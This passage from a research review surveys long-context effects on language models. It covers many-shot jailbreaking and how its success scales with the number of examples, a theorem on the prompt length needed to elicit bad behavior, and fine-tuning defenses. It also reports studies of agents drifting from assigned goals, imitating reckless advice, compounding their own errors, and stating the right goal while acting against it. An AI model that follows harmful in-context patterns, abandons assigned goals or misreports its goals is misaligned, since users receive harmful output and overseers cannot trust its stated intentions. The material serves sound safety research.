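On harmful requests, P fell by more than half. Taken at face value, even an Instruct model that has fully accepted the harmful pattern produces the expected opening only 39% of the time, so it seems to have lost some of its ability to continue the pattern. On the personality tests, P rose and K fell. K also fell on harmless commonsense questions, so a lower K doesn't show that post-training targeted a behavior.

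The evidence in one example is K · log(P₊/P₋), so a smaller K with a larger ratio can leave the evidence unchanged. The experiment shows that post-training lowered the starting probability and that examples could still overcome this, but not that everything else stayed the same. It also covered at most about 8,000 tokens, and the researchers dropped the last tenth of each context because many of the models got worse there.

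### How long a prompt has to be

A theorem from the year before gives a similar result without fitting any curves. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume a scale that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) on some behavior, such as politeness. They then make three assumptions about the model:

1. The probabilities it gives to whole texts are a mixture, α times a badly behaved component plus 1 − α times a well-behaved one, with α greater than zero.
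2. The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, each new sentence is on average more likely under the bad component than under the good one, by more than β in log probability, however much text came before.
3. The bad component is bad after any prompt. Its expected score never rises above some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, for every ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

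(1/β) · (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

Here α corresponds to the prior and β to the evidence per sentence. As in the invented case, the required prompt length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log 1/α is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. This puts α between about one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With ε at 0.1, these ranges give prompts of roughly one to seven sentences.

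Some common defenses lengthen the prompt needed to elicit bad behavior but don't prevent it. Under some further assumptions, a fixed opening instruction to behave well adds a length roughly proportional to its own. Drawing n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (log n)/β sentences, which is less than one and a half for a thousand answers and the estimates above.

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues tested the theory with stand-ins. Llama 2 13B chat served as the good component, and a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite of agreeableness served as the bad one. When they gave the chat model text written by the copy, its predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behavior turned disagreeable after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values implied. This shows that a few sentences can be enough to change one trait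 of one 2023 model, but not that the model contains a component like the copy.

The same experiment on the pretrained model gave a β about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that post-training may both lower α and raise β, because teaching a model to avoid a behavior also sharpens the distinction between the behavior and its absence. If so, the higher β could cancel the gain from a lower prior. With β five times larger, log(1/α)/β would stay the same even if post-training cut α from 1% to one in ten billion.

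The second assumption is stronger than necessary. Wolf and colleagues show that the difference per sentence can shrink as a power of the prompt's length, so later examples can have less effect than earlier ones. But the total difference must still grow without limit. If it leveled off, as Kossen and colleagues' results with flipped labels suggest it might, a low enough α would be safe at any length.

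The first assumption can fail even though a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, because it requires the bad component to stay bad through texts of any length. If a model usually returns to good behavior after a bad example, whether the context holds ten of them or ten thousand, each further bad example makes an unbroken bad run much less likely than a persistently bad component would make it. No fixed α above zero then fits runs of every length, and the theorem does not apply. Training a model to recover could therefore, in principle, do what lowering α cannot. But the recovery would have to hold at every length the context window allows, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that training on short runs will carry over to long ones.

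### Training a model to resist the examples

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* reported that fine-tuning made unwanted answers less likely at the start but did not change the slope of the curve that shows how their likelihood rises with the number of examples. A lower prior would have the same effect. Meta reported a better outcome in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It fine-tuned its models on contexts that contained demonstrations of unsafe behavior followed by a safe answer, and reported that this effectively neutralized such demonstrations, even with 256 of them.

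A later test suggests that stopping at 256 examples was too early. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B gave harmful answers at most 6% of the time with up to 256 examples, and 78% of the time with 512. Neither the proportional nor the square-root rule predicts such a sudden rise after a long flat stretch. This may be because the count of harmful answers can stay near zero while their probability climbs, then jump once a harmful answer becomes more likely than a refusal. Doubling the prompt's length may also have weakened the refusals by itself.

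Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) make the strongest claim that training can change the slope, in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were contexts full of harmful answers or insults, and the training rewarded only a final reply that broke with the pattern. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

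The researchers counted bad answers and also measured the model's loss on them, which falls as the answers become more likely. They fitted a line to the logarithm of this loss as examples accumulated, so a negative slope means that more examples make bad answers more likely. For insults, the slope went from −0.013 before fine-tuning to 0.001 after it. On two sets of harmful questions not used in training, the slope after fine-tuning was slightly above zero. At the longest contexts tested, with 48 examples for most of the sets, the fine-tuned model gave almost no inappropriate answers, while the original model was highly susceptible.

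On new questions from the one harmful set used in training, however, the slope stayed negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery project from this slope that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, a length they did not test. For that set, training flattened the curve and postponed the projected failure.

They tested contexts of at most 8,192 tokens and describe this as the model's whole window, though Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000. They acknowledge that the slope might turn downward with more examples, but they note that it did not change up to several hundred examples in Anthropic's experiments, and they suggest that training on longer contexts could fix the problem if it arose. Both points are reasonable, but the Llama 3.1 70B result is a reason for doubt. A million-token window would hold about 6,000 examples of the length they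 used, more than a hundred times as many as they tried.

They also suggest why their results disagree with Anthropic's. In some of their training contexts, the speakers in the bad conversation had made-up labels instead of the model's usual markers. They found that without these contexts, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. Two models fine-tuned against many examples can therefore differ greatly in how well they resist them, depending on how varied the training contexts were.

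The flatter slope did not come from a general loss of in-context learning. On a task that required working out from examples alone how to label the running count of ones in a string as odd or even, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original with up to 64 examples. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But in long ordinary conversations, a judge model comparing replies preferred the original's 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 22%, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the model's style.

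A flat slope still does not prove that the behavior is gone. The training taught the model to answer properly after a run of bad examples, which a model can learn without forgetting how to give bad answers. In the scaling law's terms, such a run would no longer be evidence about what comes next, but the model could still be made to give bad answers in other ways. Ackerman and Panickssery note that anyone who has a model's weights can undo its safety training with further fine-tuning. If a little fine-tuning is enough to bring the bad answers back, the model never lost the knowledge behind them.

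## What happens when the context records the model's own earlier behavior?

A deployed model writes many of the examples in its context, because its earlier replies stay there. If it treats a rude answer, a wrong sum or a shortcut as a pattern to continue, one lapse makes another more likely.

Models also read a lot of bad text, such as threatening emails they have to summarize, without imitating it. Whether a model copies something in its context depends heavily on how the context presents it.

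### Text to continue and text to consult

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested this by keeping the bad text fixed and changing only its presentation. Each prompt contained eight pieces of reckless advice about either money or extreme sports. In one version, each piece was an assistant's reply to a user's question, and the prompt ended where the next reply would begin. In the other, the same pieces appeared as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions. The model then had to answer a new question, usually about something else. They used ten sets of advice per subject and 64 questions, which gave 640 answers per subject for each version.

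The researchers looked for emergent misalignment, in which bad behavior learned in a narrow area spreads to unrelated ones. Earlier studies had found it first in models fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, then in models that saw such examples only in the context. In this study, a judge model rated each answer's alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish.

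Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial demonstrations and 0.6% of the time after the documents. For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. Some of the 64 questions involved money or physical danger, but the gap was about as large on the 35 that did not. One of these unrelated questions came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases and getting to know people.

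The judge was Claude Opus 4.8, and two people checked its work on 320 answers without knowing which version of the prompt had produced them. They agreed on 98.1% of the labels, and a third person settled the rest. Compared with the human labels, the judge missed about 15% of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. The people found misaligned answers after 31.3% of the financial demonstrations and none of the financial documents, so the gap does not come from the judge.

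The two versions differ in several ways, so the researchers also presented one set of financial advice in a series of formats, with 128 answers for each.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, next answer left open | 37.5 |
| Documents | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labeled as bad examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labeled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
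| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3 |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0 |

The question-and-answer layout has almost no effect when the prompt labels the answers as not to be imitated. But if the prompt asks the model to continue, the model treats even documents as examples to follow. Liu and colleagues call this continuation framing, where the prompt presents text as behavior to continue rather than information to consult.

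When the researchers replaced the harmful documents with safe advice of the same length and kept the request to continue, no answers were misaligned, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following could explain this pattern, because a model that obeys a request to continue a reckless style will be reckless. This explanation is weaker for the plain demonstrations, which contained no such request.

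Framing also matters when a system retrieves documents for the model. In another test, the system retrieved eight documents per question from a collection that was half harmful and half safe. When the prompt presented the documents as evidence, 1.0% of Gemini's finance answers and 2.6% of its sports answers were unsafe. When the prompt instructed Gemini to follow the behavior in the same documents, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. These questions covered the same subjects as the documents. It was less certain that the unsafe behavior spread to unrelated questions.

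### Real turns in a conversation

Text that looks like an assistant's answer differs from the model's own turns in a chat because the software marks each message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool, and post-training teaches the model to treat these roles differently. A tool message holds the result of a command or a search.

Liu and colleagues therefore put the bad advice in real message histories, as the assistant's earlier replies or as tool results. They then asked one of 35 new questions, with or without a request to continue the earlier pattern. Each figure below comes from 105 answers.

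| Model and subject | Assistant turns, no request (%) | Assistant turns, request (%) | Tool results, no request (%) | Tool results, request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1, finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1, sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

When asked to continue, Gemini imitated both kinds of message, while Grok imitated only the assistant's. The difference for Grok is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

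The first column is the closest to an ordinary conversation in which the assistant has given bad advice, and there the bad advice hardly spread to other subjects. When the demonstrations were written out inside a single prompt, between 53% and 68% of Gemini's answers to the same 35 questions were misaligned. Real chat turns may bring out more of the behavior taught in post-training, while a page of written-out exchanges looks more like a document to complete. The wording around the final question could also have contributed to the difference. Results from written-out demonstrations probably overstate how far eight bad replies in a real chat would spread to other subjects.

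Many models did not show the effect even with demonstrations. Grok 4.1 had gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 points for demonstrations of false beliefs. Kimi K2.5 had a small gap, and only for false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the researchers collected only 32 answers from each model per condition. If the answers were independent, a model that gave misaligned answers 9% of the time would have a 5% chance of giving none in 32.

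Gemini's rate fell as financial demonstrations were added, from about 40% with two to eight to 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as it increasingly refused to follow the examples. With personality statements and harmful requests, by contrast, the rates rose with more examples. The Gemini result comes from a single set of examples, so the particular examples or the longer prompt may have caused the decline. But it shows that a model can also respond to a long run of bad answers by refusing to continue the pattern.

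### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent usually repeats the same kind of task, so its earlier steps are more relevant to the next one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task so simple that every mistake is easy to identify. The context contains a dictionary that maps common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word and must add its number to a running total.

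The researchers scored each turn by whether the model added the right number to its previous total, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later turns count as errors. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, without letting them reason before answering.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Some decline is unavoidable, since a model with a constant accuracy of p per turn has a probability of pᵗ of completing t turns without an error. At 99% accuracy, that probability falls to one half after 69 turns. But accuracy per turn also fell during the conversation.

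Length or the model's earlier mistakes might have caused that fall. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose how many were wrong. They kept the number of turns the same, so only the errors changed.

With a history free of errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as Sinha and colleagues put more errors into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

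Larger models overcame the decline over long contexts but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. A long-context test that uses only error-free histories would therefore miss the problem.

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models trained to write out their thinking before each answer. They learned to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards correct results. At turn 100, their accuracy was about the same no matter how many past answers were wrong, even when all of them were. Asking other models to work step by step did not prevent self-conditioning.

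Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Training with rewards may make a model aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or, more simply, the model may start each problem afresh because the software deletes its thinking from earlier turns. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the protection might be weaker in a task where the model has to build on its earlier reasoning.

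It is hard to measure how often this happens in real agent work, where people may disagree about which step was a mistake. Sinha and colleagues searched failed runs annotated by other researchers for agents that kept repeating an earlier error. They estimate that self-conditioning resembles about 20% of failures on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. These are rough upper estimates of the role of self-conditioning, since an agent may repeat a useless search because it can't generate a better one, and would do so even without the earlier attempts in its context.

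A similar process may affect personality. Sinha and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models' personalities shifted more over a conversation. They compare self-conditioning to drifting towards a personality that makes mistakes. The change in how Claude Sonnet 5 described itself after the coding sessions in *ContextEcho* is weak evidence for this idea.

### Agents that lose their goal

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from the goal it was given at the start. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's instructions at the top of the context) set the agent's goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, which represented one quarter, the agent could buy and sell stocks. In some runs, it also received news reports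 and emails supporting the other goal, without being directly told to change.

In the harder version, the agent first had to pursue the opposite goal, building up the fund through profitable investments. It then had to notice when the fund reached a certain size, switch to reducing emissions, and sell its polluting stocks. The longer the first phase lasted, the more agents failed to switch fully. GPT-4o mini already drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but under the hardest conditions it failed to sell a few of the old ones. Agents were generally worse at undoing earlier investments than at choosing new ones.

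Arike and colleagues then tested why a longer first phase increased drift. They replaced that phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. Next they kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had said and done with a meaningless sentence. The agents did worse the more of these sentences the context contained.

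This suggests that agents were copying the form of their own earlier turns. But an agent that copies a meaningless sentence cannot trade, and the scoring counted this as complete drift. The experiment therefore shows a tendency to repeat past replies, not to adopt another goal. The models that copied nonsense tended to be the ones that drifted in the original task, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

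That study used models from 2024. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated it with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted away from the profit goal, and had it continue the run for ten steps.

In another test, each model worked towards profits for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to emissions, without announcing it, and let the model continue for 10 more steps. The table shows how five of the models responded.

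| Model | Own run under pressure | Continuing GPT-4o mini's drifted run | Own earlier run, goal changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Keeps the goal | Returns fully to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Keeps the goal | Identifies the goal, pursues it imperfectly | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keeps the goal | Continues the drift | Adopts the new goal |
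| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Keeps the goal | Identifies the goal, pursues it imperfectly | Mostly adopts the new goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the goal | Continues the drift | Keeps the old goal |

A model that does not start drifting on its own can therefore still fail to recover when its context already contains drift. Tests that begin with an empty record cannot detect this failure. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking also show that a model's ability to recover from another agent's drift is separate from its ability to drop its own old goal.

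The drifted run differs from a clean one in more than the agent's behavior. Once an agent drifted, the simulation included praise for its new direction, so the record contains approval as well as bad decisions. The new model also inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and starts with a poor score. After the longest runs, most models put each new quarter's money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered the whole budget. It could also be a failure to clean up the inherited portfolio, which would be less worrying than a change of goal.

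Unclear instructions caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini also recovered, but it did so consistently only when the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A model's general tendency to put the system prompt above the user's wishes poorly predicted whether it would recover. When the two conflicted directly, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model outside the GPT family, but it drifted the most readily when it continued a bad run.

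Recovery also depended on the task. In a second simulation by Menon and colleagues, the agent orders patients in an emergency room. It was instructed to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B failed to recover after taking over a run that had already drifted. Ordering patients is simpler than managing a portfolio, and a new ordering replaces earlier mistakes, whereas bad investments stay in the portfolio. With five runs per experiment and ten in the trading simulation, small differences between models mean little.

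### Stated goals and actual behavior

One could ask an agent from time to time what its goal is. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) is useful for thinking about this check because it separates what a model says it believes from how it acts. It defines a belief shift as a change in either one after a context c has built up. For a question x and a stated answer y, the probability changes from p(y | x) with no context to p(y | x, c). For behavior, an action a, such as the choice of a tool, replaces the answer y. The context may come from someone trying to persuade the model, or just from reading and research the model does for a task.

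Arike and colleagues asked each of the older agents for its goal at the end of the run, and those that drifted more in their trading also named the wrong goal more often. GPT-4o mini named the wrong goal in a large majority of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. Several of the newer models that Menon and colleagues tested named the right goal but did not carry it out. A developer would have to check what these models do, because their stated goals would be falsely reassuring.

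### When drift levels off

If errors cause more errors, one might expect any agent to deteriorate until it fails completely. Whether it does depends on the strength of the feedback. As an invented example, suppose a model makes an error on 1% of turns after a clean history, and that a share f of errors in its history adds b · f to that rate. The error rate then settles where it equals the share of errors that produces it:

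f = 0.01 + b · f, so f = 0.01 / (1 − b).

With b at 0.5, the rate settles at 2%. At 0.9 it settles at 10%, and at 0.99 every turn is eventually wrong. The damage from copying mistakes therefore depends heavily on b. Reasoning seems to lower b in the running-total task, whereas lowering the 1% only delays or reduces the damage.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' predictions moved from those of a reference model that kept to the goal. Over many turns the distance leveled off, and reminders reduced it. Zhu and Yuan also found steady compliance up to turn 50, which suggests that decline isn't inevitable. But in both studies the model mostly worked from a record of its own behavior, and it could start from a much worse point if someone else had filled the record with errors.

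### What developers have said

Developers have acknowledged problems with long conversations since the first public chatbots based on large language models. In February 2023, a few days after Microsoft opened Bing chat to testers, users published long conversations in which the chatbot had become hostile or declared its love for them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to reply in a tone the company had not intended. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, then began to relax the limit within days.

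In August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in distress worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a crisis line at first, then after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model remained more than 95% reliable in longer conversations.

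These statements confirm that the problem occurs outside experiments, but they do not identify its cause. In a real conversation, the user's messages build up along with the model's, so the model's earlier behavior is only one part of the context. A persistent user may keep arguing until the model stops refusing, and an upset user may change the subject and tone of the conversation.

### Remedies

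Starting a new conversation removes the record, so it works against any failure the record causes. Microsoft's limit removed the whole record, while Sinha and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent turns. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma 3 12B kept its running total correct. This task suits the method unusually well because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. An agent that changes a large program, however, may need a decision it made two hundred steps earlier.

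A common compromise is to replace the old part of the context with a summary. This saves space and removes the turns that a model might copy. But a summary can leave out a restriction that the user mentioned once, such as a folder the agent must not touch, because none of the recent work involved that folder. It can also omit failed attempts, so the agent repeats them, or present a guess as a fact. It may not preserve who said what, either. Grok 4.1 ignored bad advice when it came from a tool but imitated it when it appeared in the assistant's own turns, and it could not make that distinction if a summary merged both into one paragraph of plain text.

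A summary can make drift harder to notice. Suppose an agent with the goal of cutting emissions has been buying oil stocks, and it summarizes its current strategy as investing in energy companies with high returns. It then continues its work from a context that records the mistake as the plan. Copying the original instructions word for word into the new context would guard against this better than letting the model restate them.

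Clearer instructions help when the model has misunderstood its task or gives too much weight to what others say in the context. Arike and colleagues added a few sentences telling the agent that its assigned goal was its only one, which nearly eliminated drift under outside pressure. These sentences were not enough when the agent had to depart from its own earlier actions.

Instructions can also change how a model treats a block of text. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, 40% to 56% of Gemini's answers were misaligned when prompts asked it to continue harmful text. When a system message described the text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each of four conditions were misaligned. In a separate check, the model could still extract a code from text marked this way, so the message did not simply make it ignore the text. The researchers did not test attacks designed to get around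 the message or attacks spread over several turns.

Asking a model to check its own work is less dependable. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total on every turn, Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks used up the context window sooner and accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

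Training on long conversations would directly address the model's tendency to copy its earlier behavior. The conversations would have to include bad turns followed by a good one, as in Ackerman and Panickssery's work, and be as long as those agents encounter in deployment. Reinforcement learning already provides some of this practice, because the model has to recover from its own mistakes to earn the reward. The Qwen3 thinking models' resistance to copying is encouraging, but the software also removes their earlier reasoning, so it is unclear how much of that resistance comes from training.

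Resistance to drift is not always desirable. Menon and colleagues note that an agent's tendency to lose its goal currently limits how long it could pursue a harmful one, and that a more persistent agent might also be harder to correct. A developer therefore needs an agent that can disregard earlier behavior in its context while still following new instructions. GPT-5.1 did both in the trading simulation. It returned to its goal after another agent's drift, and it gave up its old goal when the system prompt changed.

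## Is in-context learning a form of gradient descent?

One influential proposal is that examples and earlier turns change a model's behavior through a computation that amounts to gradient descent, the procedure that sets a model's weights during training. If so, a long context would act much like further training on the same text, and results about fine-tuning would help predict its effects.

For small, simplified models, researchers have proved versions of the claim that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent. The evidence is much weaker for language models trained on ordinary text. These models may instead be identifying which familiar task the examples come from, or finding patterns earlier in the context and copying them.

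### One step of gradient descent

Suppose a program predicts y as w · x, where w is a single weight. It has two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and must predict y for x = 3. Both examples fit the rule y = 2x, so the right answer is 6.

Gradient descent starts from some weight, here 0, and measures how wrong the predictions are. A common loss for this kind of problem is half the sum of the squared errors:

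L(w) = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient is the slope of this loss, which is Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) · xᵢ. At w = 0 it is (−2) · 1 + (−4) · 2 = −10. A negative slope means that a larger weight would lower the loss. Each step moves the weight against the slope, by an amount that depends on the step size η:

new w = w − η · slope.

With a step size of 0.1, one step moves the weight from 0 to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3, half the correct answer of 6. A second step raises the prediction to 4.5 and a third to 5.25, since each step halves the remaining error.

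### The same step in an attention layer

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a single attention layer can make the same prediction as a step of gradient descent without changing any weights. They simplified the layer to linear attention by removing the softmax, so the scores multiply the values directly. They also put each example's x and y into one token.

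With suitable weights, the layer uses each example's x as its key and y as its value, and the new x as the query. For a new x of 3, the scores of the two examples are 1 · 3 = 3 and 2 · 3 = 6. Multiplying each score by its example's value and adding the results gives 3 · 2 + 6 · 4 = 30. The layer then multiplies this sum by a fixed 0.1, so its prediction is also 3.

The two methods agree because they compute the same sum in a different order:

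(η Σ yᵢxᵢ) · x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

Gradient descent combines the examples into a weight of 1, then multiplies that weight by 3. Attention compares each example with the new input, then adds up the results, so the weight of 1 never appears in its calculation.

If the starting weight is not zero, each example's value is its error under that weight instead of its y. The layer's own weights therefore contain the starting weight and the step size, while the task comes entirely from the context. Von Oswald and colleagues divide the loss by the number of examples, so their step size has to be 0.2 to give a prediction of 3.

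Additional layers can take further steps of gradient descent. The first layer can also replace each example's y with the remaining error, which turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into (1, 1) and (2, 2). A second layer of the same kind then adds 0.1 · (1 · 3 · 1 + 2 · 3 · 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, the same result as two steps of gradient descent.

The softmax in ordinary attention breaks this equality. It would turn the scores 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, so the output would be about 3.9. One softmax head with these keys and values can only output a weighted average of the values, so it could never predict more than 4. A full model can avoid this limit by combining several heads and layers, but the simple proof no longer applies.

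### What small models learn to do

To test whether training finds the weights constructed to perform a gradient step, von Oswald and colleagues trained a linear attention layer on randomly generated regression problems, each with ten examples of ten input numbers. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. After a correction for scale, its weights also matched the constructed ones closely enough that averaging the two sets left the loss unchanged.

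The trained layer even failed in the same way as gradient descent. A step size that suits small inputs is far too large for big ones. In the example above, multiplying every x and y in the context by ten would raise the prediction for x = 3 from 3 to 300. On inputs larger than those in training, the errors of the trained layer and of gradient descent grew together, which is good evidence that both follow the same rule.

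Theory also gives a reason to expect this result. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single linear attention layer reaches its lowest possible loss on linear regression data by taking one gradient step. So if training succeeds on that data, the layer must learn this method or an equivalent one.

Models with more layers match plain gradient descent less closely. The five-layer models of von Oswald and colleagues did better than five steps of plain gradient descent. Their predictions fitted a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer, which speeds up the later steps. The best method can also depend on the number of examples. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) analyzed a linear model with two inputs and two layers that share their weights. When the model trains on fewer than 15 examples per context, the best solution only rescales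 the gradient, but with 15 or more it also rotates the gradient.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, studied transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with the softmax left in. They proved that a few layers with suitable weights can carry out a gradient step on one example. But when they trained such models on contexts of 40 examples, the models ended up with different methods depending on their depth:

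| Layers | Closest known method | Prediction for x = 3 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, though not a close match | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression | Between 0 and 6 |
| 8 or more | Least squares | 6 |

Least squares directly finds the weight with the lowest loss, which is 2 here. Ridge regression does the same but adds a penalty for large weights. In the example, its weight is 10/(5 + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 5 the weight is 1, so ridge regression also predicts 3.

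A single prediction therefore isn't enough to tell which method produced it, so an experimenter has to change the data. With a third example, (4, 8), the same gradient step would overshoot and predict 12.6, while ridge regression with the same penalty would predict about 4.8.

Ridge regression also gives the Bayes-optimal predictions for this kind of problem when λ equals the variance of the noise in the examples divided by the prior variance of the weights. When Akyürek and colleagues added noise, the large models behaved like ridge regression with this λ at every noise level they tried. Models trained specifically to learn from examples can therefore become close to ideal Bayesian learners.

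Akyürek and colleagues also trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read quantities from the models' activations. It could recover Σ xᵢyᵢ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weight from about layer 12. These models may therefore represent something like the learned weight, which the single linear layer never computes. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

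Even on simple regression problems, gradient descent is one of several methods a transformer can learn, and it describes the shallowest models best.

### A context as a change of weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a context has the same effect on a layer's output as leaving the context out and changing some weights. This result is more general because it does not depend on linear attention or regression.

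In a transformer, each attention layer passes its output to a small ordinary network, which begins by multiplying it by a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for some token without the context, and a′ the output with it. The context changes the result of the multiplication from Wa to Wa′. To get the same result without the context, one needs a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. As long as a is not zero, the smallest such change is

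ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²,

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. A column multiplied by a row gives a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. Fine-tuning would usually change a matrix in a much less restricted way.

For example, let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, and suppose that the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The difference is (0, 1), so ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The new matrix W + ΔW has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 1), as required.

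The researchers call this an implicit weight update. The model never computes ΔW. It computes Wa′ in the usual way, and the update mathematically describes a different calculation that would have had the same result.

The update also depends on the query. Suppose the same context changes the attention output for a second question from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The matrix from the first question leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so it gives the wrong result. The second question needs a ΔW with the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). One matrix could handle both questions, but a third question could easily require a change that no matrix of this size can produce while also handling the first two.

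Ordinary training makes one change to the weights that applies to every later input. In a general transformer, a context corresponds to a new change for each token, including each token the model generates. Linear attention is partly an exception, since it can combine the whole context into a fixed matrix before the question arrives. In the regression example, that matrix is the single number Σ xᵢyᵢ = 10.

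Dherin and colleagues tried to approximate the changing updates with a fixed one, which they call a thought patch. They computed the updates for up to 100 queries, then fitted one matrix to all of them. Using more queries made the patch more accurate on new ones. They tested this with a one-layer transformer on linear regression problems, so it is still unclear how well a fixed patch could replace a long document or conversation.

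Their paper also describes how the implicit weights change as each token joins the context, and presents these changes as gradient descent. The researchers point out that this description follows from algebra alone. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −3 for no reason. With a step size of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss −5w, and the second is a gradient step on the loss 8w. One can describe any sequence of numbers this way by choosing a new loss at each step to fit the move already made.

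The comparison with training is meaningful only if the loss measures performance on the task. Dherin and colleagues show that it does for linear attention with specially chosen weights, where their formula reduces to the gradient step in the example above. In experiments on linear regression with softmax attention, they also found that the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as those from real fine-tuning and lowered the loss at a similar rate.

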